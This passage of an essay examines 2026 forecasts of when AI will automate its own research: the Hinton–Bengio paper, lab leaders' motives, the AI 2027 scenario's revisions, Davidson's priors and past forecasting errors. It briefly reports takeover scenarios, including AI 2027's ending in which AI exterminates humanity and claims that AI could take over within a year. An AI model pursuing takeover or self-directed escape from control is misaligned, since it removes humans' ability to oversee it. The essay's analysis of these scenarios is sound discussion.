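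The September paper by Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors is less specific about dates but explains its reasoning more carefully. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development "within a few years, and possibly all of it". Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends largely on the returns to research effort, which they call r. Better AI has the same effect as adding researchers, but each discovery is harder to make than the last. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added effort and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates.

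One analysis of past progress in three subfields of AI gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. The co-authors say that their data are limited and that other things could slow progress, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, or training runs that take three months regardless of how many researchers there are.

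The company employees among them signed in a personal capacity, as InfoCom notes in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft to anything. In a post on 3 October, reported by the Chinese journalist 董 in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe one could happen soon.

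### What they gain by saying so

Some colleagues who once disapproved of such forecasts now make them, and naming a date can attract money, staff and political attention. But being wrong has become riskier, because someone who predicts a date two years away will still have the job when it arrives.

Investors are an obvious audience for these predictions. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed to go public in June 2026. A company that may soon automate research is worth more than one that sells a good chatbot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and boasting of a $30 trillion market when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. The leading company usually loses least from a general slowdown. Quartz had already written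 that Amodei's January essay read partly as "a positioning statement".

Telling investors that products like yours might seize the internet is an odd way to attract them, though it does advertise how powerful the products are. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a plea that doesn't go nearly far enough. The text alone can't settle which is right, and a better test would be to compare the essays with the companies' share prospectuses, where misleading statements can bring legal penalties. It would mean little if a prospectus were only vaguer than the essays, because lawyers usually make such documents vaguer. But if it assumed that human researchers would still be doing most of the work in 2035, that would be strong evidence that the essays were insincere.

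In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that many people who accepted jobs at Anthropic chose it for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice, so that those companies will copy it. He is discussing safety practices, not dates, but a reputation for safety mostly attracts people who think the danger is close enough to be worth working on.

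The little evidence available suggests that laboratory leaders don't name early dates merely to attract recruits. If they did, people inside the companies should hear later dates or disbelieve the public ones. But Anthropic's staff had high expectations for 2030 in the survey by Sacher and colleagues. Devor relays a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was open to slowing down but doubted its competitors would coordinate. The report came out a day before Amodei's essay, and Altman then publicly supported Amodei's proposal. What executives tell their staff is still weak evidence, because they know it may leak.

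People who want to warn of a danger have their own reason to prefer early dates, since few governments will hurry to prepare for something forty years away. Of these people, Hinton is the least likely to have a financial motive. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Geoffrey Hinton* notes that he no longer has a financial stake in AI's success, which perhaps makes him franker than Altman. He could still exaggerate to be heard. One sign of this would be if he never moved his date later, whatever happened to the technology.

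Dates also help people who want new laws. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with employee-level access, and set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He knows that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Chinese commentators suspected a different motive, and Alberto quotes the Global Times describing the plan as an attempt to curb China's development of AI.

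Asking for some of these rules suggests that the dates are sincere. The September paper proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving, and that they allow outside audits. Those figures would quickly expose a company that had automated much less than it claimed. Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Support for coordinated limits on speed is weaker evidence of good faith, because such limits might protect the companies already in front.

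Some people have sincerely changed their minds. Hinton and Horvitz are the best candidates, since both now make statements that are hard to reconcile with their earlier ones. Amodei doesn't claim to have changed his view of the trend. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he might not have predicted how far it would go in writing code. He is probably sincere, but people who already expected powerful AI soon were more likely to start companies to build it, so their sincerity is little evidence that they are right.

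### Those who hold back

Many researchers remain doubtful. In March 2025 AAAI published a report by another presidential panel, on the future of AI research. The panel surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about current approaches, so someone could agree with them and still expect a new idea to produce AGI in five years.

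The survey is also old for this field. In the year after the report came out, the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete grew more than tenfold, by METR's measure. This does not prove the majority wrong. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from models that make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, and people can reasonably disagree about whether this is a new approach or an old one on a larger scale.

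Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, took no part in their paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. That alone would mean little, but in September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His objection is also to the method, and it doesn't commit him to a late date.

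Several of the people who name early dates avoid the word AGI. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", and in a 2024 essay he complained that "AGI" was imprecise and carried too much science fiction and hype. Clark gives his probabilities for automated AI research, and OpenAI's target is an automated AI researcher. Automating research is still an ambitious goal, but it lets a forecaster skip the argument about what general intelligence is. It is also the step the forecasters consider most urgent, because a machine that improves AI could speed up everything after it. OpenAI also still uses "AGI", and its September post opens with a sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

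The word "AGI" has also had legal consequences. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights depended on the panel's decision. An executive whose company has such a contract has good reason to use the word carefully in interviews.

The United States government has meanwhile adopted the term "super intelligence". In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay. Axios reported that month that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, and in October Gizmodo reported that Trump had put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The government's use of the term is not evidence that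 superintelligence is near, and Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed. But a researcher who talks about superintelligence now sounds much less eccentric than Legg did in 2010.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his colleagues probably have the most to lose of any forecasters. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario for how AI might become superintelligent. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, AI in this scenario learns to code without human help in 2027, uses this ability to improve itself, and becomes superintelligent later that year. In one of the scenario's endings, it then wipes out humanity to make room for its own infrastructure.

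AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely single year, which is different from the year by which the chance passes 50%. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year 10% or less, and still expect to wait until after 2030. Kokotajlo later said that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published, which few readers would have guessed from the title.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
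|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Autonomous coding, then superintelligence | 2027 |
| December 2025 | The project's new model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | The project's new model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
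| November 2026 | All the project's forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that the company would rather lay off all its human researchers than stop using it, even if they are the best in the world. The second milestone is harder, so the later rows of the table understate how far the forecasts have moved.

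When the group published its new model at the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and gave his own date as around 2030. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, explains that the new model allowed for shortages of electricity and chips and for delays in building data centres. He had thought the original was close to fortune-telling. But he also admits that he first thought the excitement over ChatGPT was overdone, and soon realised it had been a turning point.

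Other commentators criticized the scenario more harshly. The Hungarian site Qubit quotes the AI researcher Andrea Castagna in *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), a title that means roughly "AI isn't developing fast enough, so the end of the world will have to wait". Castagna says that such models leave out a great deal and that nobody has made clear why a superintelligence would want to exterminate people. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had earlier called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Fazl Barez, who works on AI safety at Oxford, told The Independent that he disagreed with its timeline but thought it had started an important discussion.

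In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast for an automated coder more than a year earlier. METR's new measurements, which anyone can check, and the latest models had convinced them that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. He made that judgement because one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had impressed him.

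By August the group had become less confident in its method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", which is how much faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, then after 18 months the extra will be 4 and they will work five times as fast. The forecaster continues the trend until it reaches the uplift that an automated coder would give. Changing methods moved their dates only slightly.

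The November update rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. If AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, its own effect could be as small as a factor of 1.2 or as large as 2.4. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the conclusion.

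The blogger thezvi takes short timelines seriously, though in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He complains that many people now revising their dates ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months, and he worries that some have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

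Over 19 months, critics had attacked these forecasters for dates that were too early, laughed at them for moving the dates later, and then scolded them for being slow to move them back. A group that mainly wanted attention could have avoided the ridicule by leaving its dates alone. These forecasters published a later, less exciting forecast, which is fairly good evidence that they report what they believe. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, since their central dates for similar milestones have moved by several years in both directions.

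Their latest forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down much, but Amodei wants laws that would. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until people know how to keep such systems safe. If companies or governments listen to them, 2027 may pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody will know whether the forecast would have come true.

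## Whether past failures discredit present forecasts

When AI researchers predict human-level AI within a few years, an obvious objection is that people in their field have made the same prediction before and were wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the early forecasts partly because he and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy had heard a version of this argument, which held that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well.

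The argument that past failures discredit present forecasts is reasonable. People use it when they doubt a builder who always says he is nearly finished. In that case, the same person makes each estimate in the same way and is always late. The argument applies to AI only if today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones, make their forecasts in a similar way, and err in the same direction.

### The people and their methods

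The famous failed predictions came from a few founders of the field who knew one another and were looking at the same few programs, so they are closer to one shared mistake than to several independent ones. Most of the computer scientists polled in 1972 expected a longer wait than the founders did, and the expert-systems bust had little to do with human-level AI, so neither adds much to the record of failed predictions.

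The heads of AI laboratories resemble the founders in ways that the thousands of researchers who answer anonymous surveys mostly do not. Like the founders, laboratory heads build the systems they make forecasts about, need other people's money, and sound sure of themselves. The failures of the 1960s are therefore a better reason to doubt a date from OpenAI or Anthropic than one from a survey.

The methods have changed too, since the founders had no measured trend to extend. It is hard to say whether the newer methods work over long periods, because hardly anybody has graded old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a large, properly graded set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found none. Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear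 whether a program that can only pass IQ tests would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were.

Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting is hopeless tend to list a few forecasts that failed badly, while people who believe in it list a few that look prescient. The argument from AI's past usually relies on a few bad failures. A fair test would need all the forecasts, including the dull ones nobody quotes.

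### What seventy years of failure weigh

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson estimated how likely a person should think human-level AI is in the years ahead if they know only that people have been trying to build it since 1956 and have not yet succeeded.

He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure someone could be that the sun would rise tomorrow if they knew only that it had risen every day so far. The rule treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the estimated chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Before any failures that is 1/2, so the rule implies a 50% chance of human-level AI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, though ambitious research rarely succeeds that quickly.

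Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a larger number, k, which stands for how hard the problem looked at the start. If the chance in the first year is 1/k, the chance after n failed years is 1/(k + n). (This is the simplest version. Another setting in his model controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate.)

For a ten-year forecast, one multiplies together the chances of failing in each of the ten years:

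(k + n − 1)/(k + n) × (k + n)/(k + n + 1) × … × (k + n + 8)/(k + n + 9)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (k + n − 1)/(k + n + 9). The chance of success within ten years is one minus this, or 10/(k + n + 9). The table counts 1957 to 2026 as 70 failed years.

| Chance in the first year | Chance of 70 failures in a row | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
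|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 41% | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 300 | 81% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Failure is strong evidence only against someone who expected success, so the record counts heavily against the founders' view of how hard AI was and hardly at all against a more modest one. Someone who began by putting the chance of success in a single year at 1 in 300 gave seventy years of failure an 81% chance, and has learned little from them. Their estimate for a single year has fallen from 0.33% to 0.27%. For someone who started at 1 in 50, the estimate has fallen from 2% to 0.83%. Someone who started at 1 in 2 has learned that they badly misjudged the problem.

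Davidson prefers a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the first-year chance, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He based this on loose comparisons with other technologies. One comparison listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. By that standard, AI is not late yet. However, the list leaves out fields that failed, which Davidson tried to allow for in his more conservative estimate.

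Seventy years of failure cannot by themselves push the chance of human-level AI in the next ten years far below 2.6%. Anyone who puts it that low has to believe that the problem always looked likely to take many centuries. The rule doesn't support forecasts of 2027 or 2028 either, because 70 failures keep the ten-year chance below 12.5%, however optimistic the starting estimate. A forecaster who goes much higher must be relying on something other than the record of failure.

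### Evidence that the rule ignores

The rule leaves out the progress of AI itself. It gives the same answer whether the year's best program plays checkers or writes history essays. Davidson lists this as one of the rule's weaknesses, and grants that some people consider AI progress the most important evidence there is. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Given the systems of 2026, the omission may well make those figures too low.

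He partly repaired the rule by changing what counted as a trial from a year to a small percentage increase in total research effort, or a small increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Both were growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain far more than their share of the trials. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power. His overall estimate, which mixed the three and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

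One can also add the missing evidence at the end. A starting chance of 1 in 300 gives odds of 10 to 369 for success in the next ten years. For the odds to be even, today's evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely if human-level AI is less than ten years away as if it is not. With a starting chance of 1 in 50, it would have to be about 12 times as likely.

METR has found that AI systems complete longer and longer software tasks. Someone who thinks such a trend could easily stall short of human-level AI might judge it three times as likely to appear if AI is on course to reach human level as if it isn't. That ratio raises the 2.6% probability to only about 7.5%. Someone who finds such a stall hard to imagine will use a much larger ratio. Their disagreement is about present-day models, and what Simon said in 1960 won't settle it.

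### Forecasts that were too early

The record since 2016 is a better test of whether AI forecasts are still too optimistic, as the founders' were, and some plainly have been. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

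The five years in Hinton's forecast ended in 2021, and the ten end in late 2026. Software now helps read many kinds of scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading images. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and talk to other doctors, so a machine could read images better than they do without replacing them.

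Carmakers and technology companies made similar promises about driverless cars. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021. Neither happened on time, and Ford gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in a few American cities. The technology works, but people still drive nearly all the world's cars.

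### Forecasts that were too late

Other forecasts have missed in the opposite direction. Alexander graded the answers to Katja Grace's 2016 survey, in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 achievements. Of the forecasts he could score by 2023, six put the achievement too early and six too late. The researchers correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

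The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. Nine of the achievements came earlier than the researchers predicted, and none came later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program beat professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027.

The score of nine to none is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks. Alexander graded the 2022 answers in 2023, and the earliest date in them was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. The size of the misses is stronger evidence. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges credited it with five achievements that the researchers had expected to be four to ten years away.

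Alexander suspects that the researchers gave much the same waiting times in both surveys. If people always say that a medium-hard task is about seven years away, they will be accurate when it does take seven years but far off when it takes a few months, so the researchers' accuracy in 2016 may have been partly luck.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade, because a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a definite score. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021, in which skilled forecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely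 unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. A year later he forecast both scores for July 2023 and was about right, so forecasters can learn from such misses.

In the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts, both groups again underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave chances of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that models later achieved on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. The superforecasters, whose general skill did not help them with AI, gave 9%, 7% and 20%. Yet the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions that it could grade by mid-2025, including many that were not about AI.

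The institute's standing panel has kept making the same kind of error. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. Two extra problems are weak evidence, though the earlier misses were in the same direction.

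A model nearly reached the panel's next forecast while people were still filling in the survey. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about METR's time horizons, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best horizon was then an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also puts the median expert's forecast for an eight-hour horizon at 2030. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from three hours to eight in about half a year.

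A wider set of questions gives a more mixed picture than these examples, in which forecasters expected too little. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, graded 69 forecasts made on the Metaculus website. The forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, he found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate. He acknowledges that some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. Several were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

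Whether forecasts are too early or too late seems to depend on the kind of task. Planned Obsolescence notes that, compared with researchers' predictions in the 2016 survey, AI advanced more slowly in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. Driverless cars, a form of robotics, fit this pattern. This record contradicts any argument that assumes forecasts are always too early or always too late.

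Some prominent doubters have admitted they were surprised. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought "anything even remotely like a human mind" was hundreds of years away, and said in 2023 that the acceleration had caught him completely off guard. LeCun (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, says it surprised him that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, although he had advocated that general kind of learning for years. He remains sceptical of large language models, and he may be right. But if being surprised about text doesn't discredit his present view, Simon's mistake about 1980 is hardly a reason to dismiss other people's present forecasts.

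### Why test scores say little about human-level AI

Experts have often underestimated benchmark scores, but that is weak evidence that their dates for human-level AI, such as the 2050 given by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, are too late. A benchmark measures how fast AI is improving at one kind of problem. Faster progress than expected would bring human-level AI sooner, but experts can't work out when it will arrive without also knowing how far there is to go.

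The date of high-level machine intelligence also depends on the slowest skill, because machines must be able to do every task. A forecaster could underestimate AI progress on every mathematics and programming test and still be right about 2050 if some part of nursing or plumbing takes until then to automate. The panel leaves out physical work, so slow progress in robotics matters much less to its date, but a single office job that is hard to automate could still delay it.

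There is also no agreed way to infer real consequences from test scores. Experts disagree widely about what a high score would imply, even on tests of AI research skill, which ought to be among the most relevant. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small pilot survey to find out where 8 experts and 10 superforecasters disagreed. The survey described hypothetical test results and asked what would follow from each. Two people could therefore forecast the same score correctly and still expect very different consequences.

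Weak evidence should still change some forecasts. A panelist who chose 2050 partly because hard programming seemed likely to take until 2030 should now choose an earlier date, but one who had some other obstacle in mind has much less reason to revise.

### False alarms and missed warnings

People may act on a forecast that turns out to be premature. If medical schools had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, patients would now have fewer radiologists and no machine able to do the whole job. Premature forecasts also make people less likely to believe later ones and more receptive to the argument that past failures discredit present predictions.

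The harm from a missed warning comes later and is harder to notice. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that badly underestimating AI progress could be very risky, because it leaves people unprepared for what the systems can do. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews writes that he once thought several people, including the future Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. He now thinks he judged that badly. Matthews was at least wrong about these people, though those whose bets succeeded are a poor sample of everyone who made one.

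Mistaken forecasts can also misdirect funding. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* alleges that Open Philanthropy held mistaken views about when AI would arrive, and that these views controlled its funding at the expense of saner ones. The writer invited readers to refute this belief. Open Philanthropy did publish Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance by 2036 and Cotra's median of 2050, which look late beside the dates that laboratory leaders now give. But Davidson also recalls that in 2016 its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%, so the organisation had not dismissed the possibility.

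How likely human-level AI must be to justify preparing for it depends on how much would be lost by preparing and how much by being caught unprepared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing means a loss of 1 and being caught unprepared means a loss of 20. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of human-level AI in the next ten years is above 5%. Davidson's rule gives 2.6% from a starting probability of 1 in 300 and 7.8% from 1 in 50, so the choice of starting probability determines whether preparing is worthwhile. If the loss from being unprepared is 100, the threshold drops to 1% and both figures are above it. This reasoning can justify preparing for almost anything if the imagined loss is big enough. It also supports modest measures, such as testing models before release, much better than a long halt to research, which would mean a loss far greater than 1.

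A habit of caution cannot reduce both false alarms and missed arrivals at once. If ten technologies each have a 30% chance of arriving within a decade, three will arrive on average. A researcher who warns about anything with a chance above 20% will raise ten alarms, about seven of them false. A colleague who waits for 50% will raise none and miss about three arrivals. Both know the same amount about the technologies, but the colleague has a cleaner record because nobody keeps a list of the warnings that people decided not to give.

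After the early forecasts failed, AI researchers became more reluctant to predict when human-level AI would arrive. This served them well for decades, because it did not arrive and they had no failed predictions to retract. Their reluctance would have looked just as wise if human-level AI had been less than a year away.

Better knowledge can reduce both errors, as it did in Steinhardt's second round of forecasts, but shifting every date cannot. Alexander warns against using doubts about forecasts "to have uncertainty only in one direction". One reader may add ten years to every date because forecasters fall for hype, while another takes ten years off because new technology blindsides experts. Many of the forecasters have already tried to allow for both biases. Adding ten years will lead to fewer false alarms, but if the original date was right, the warning will come ten years too late.
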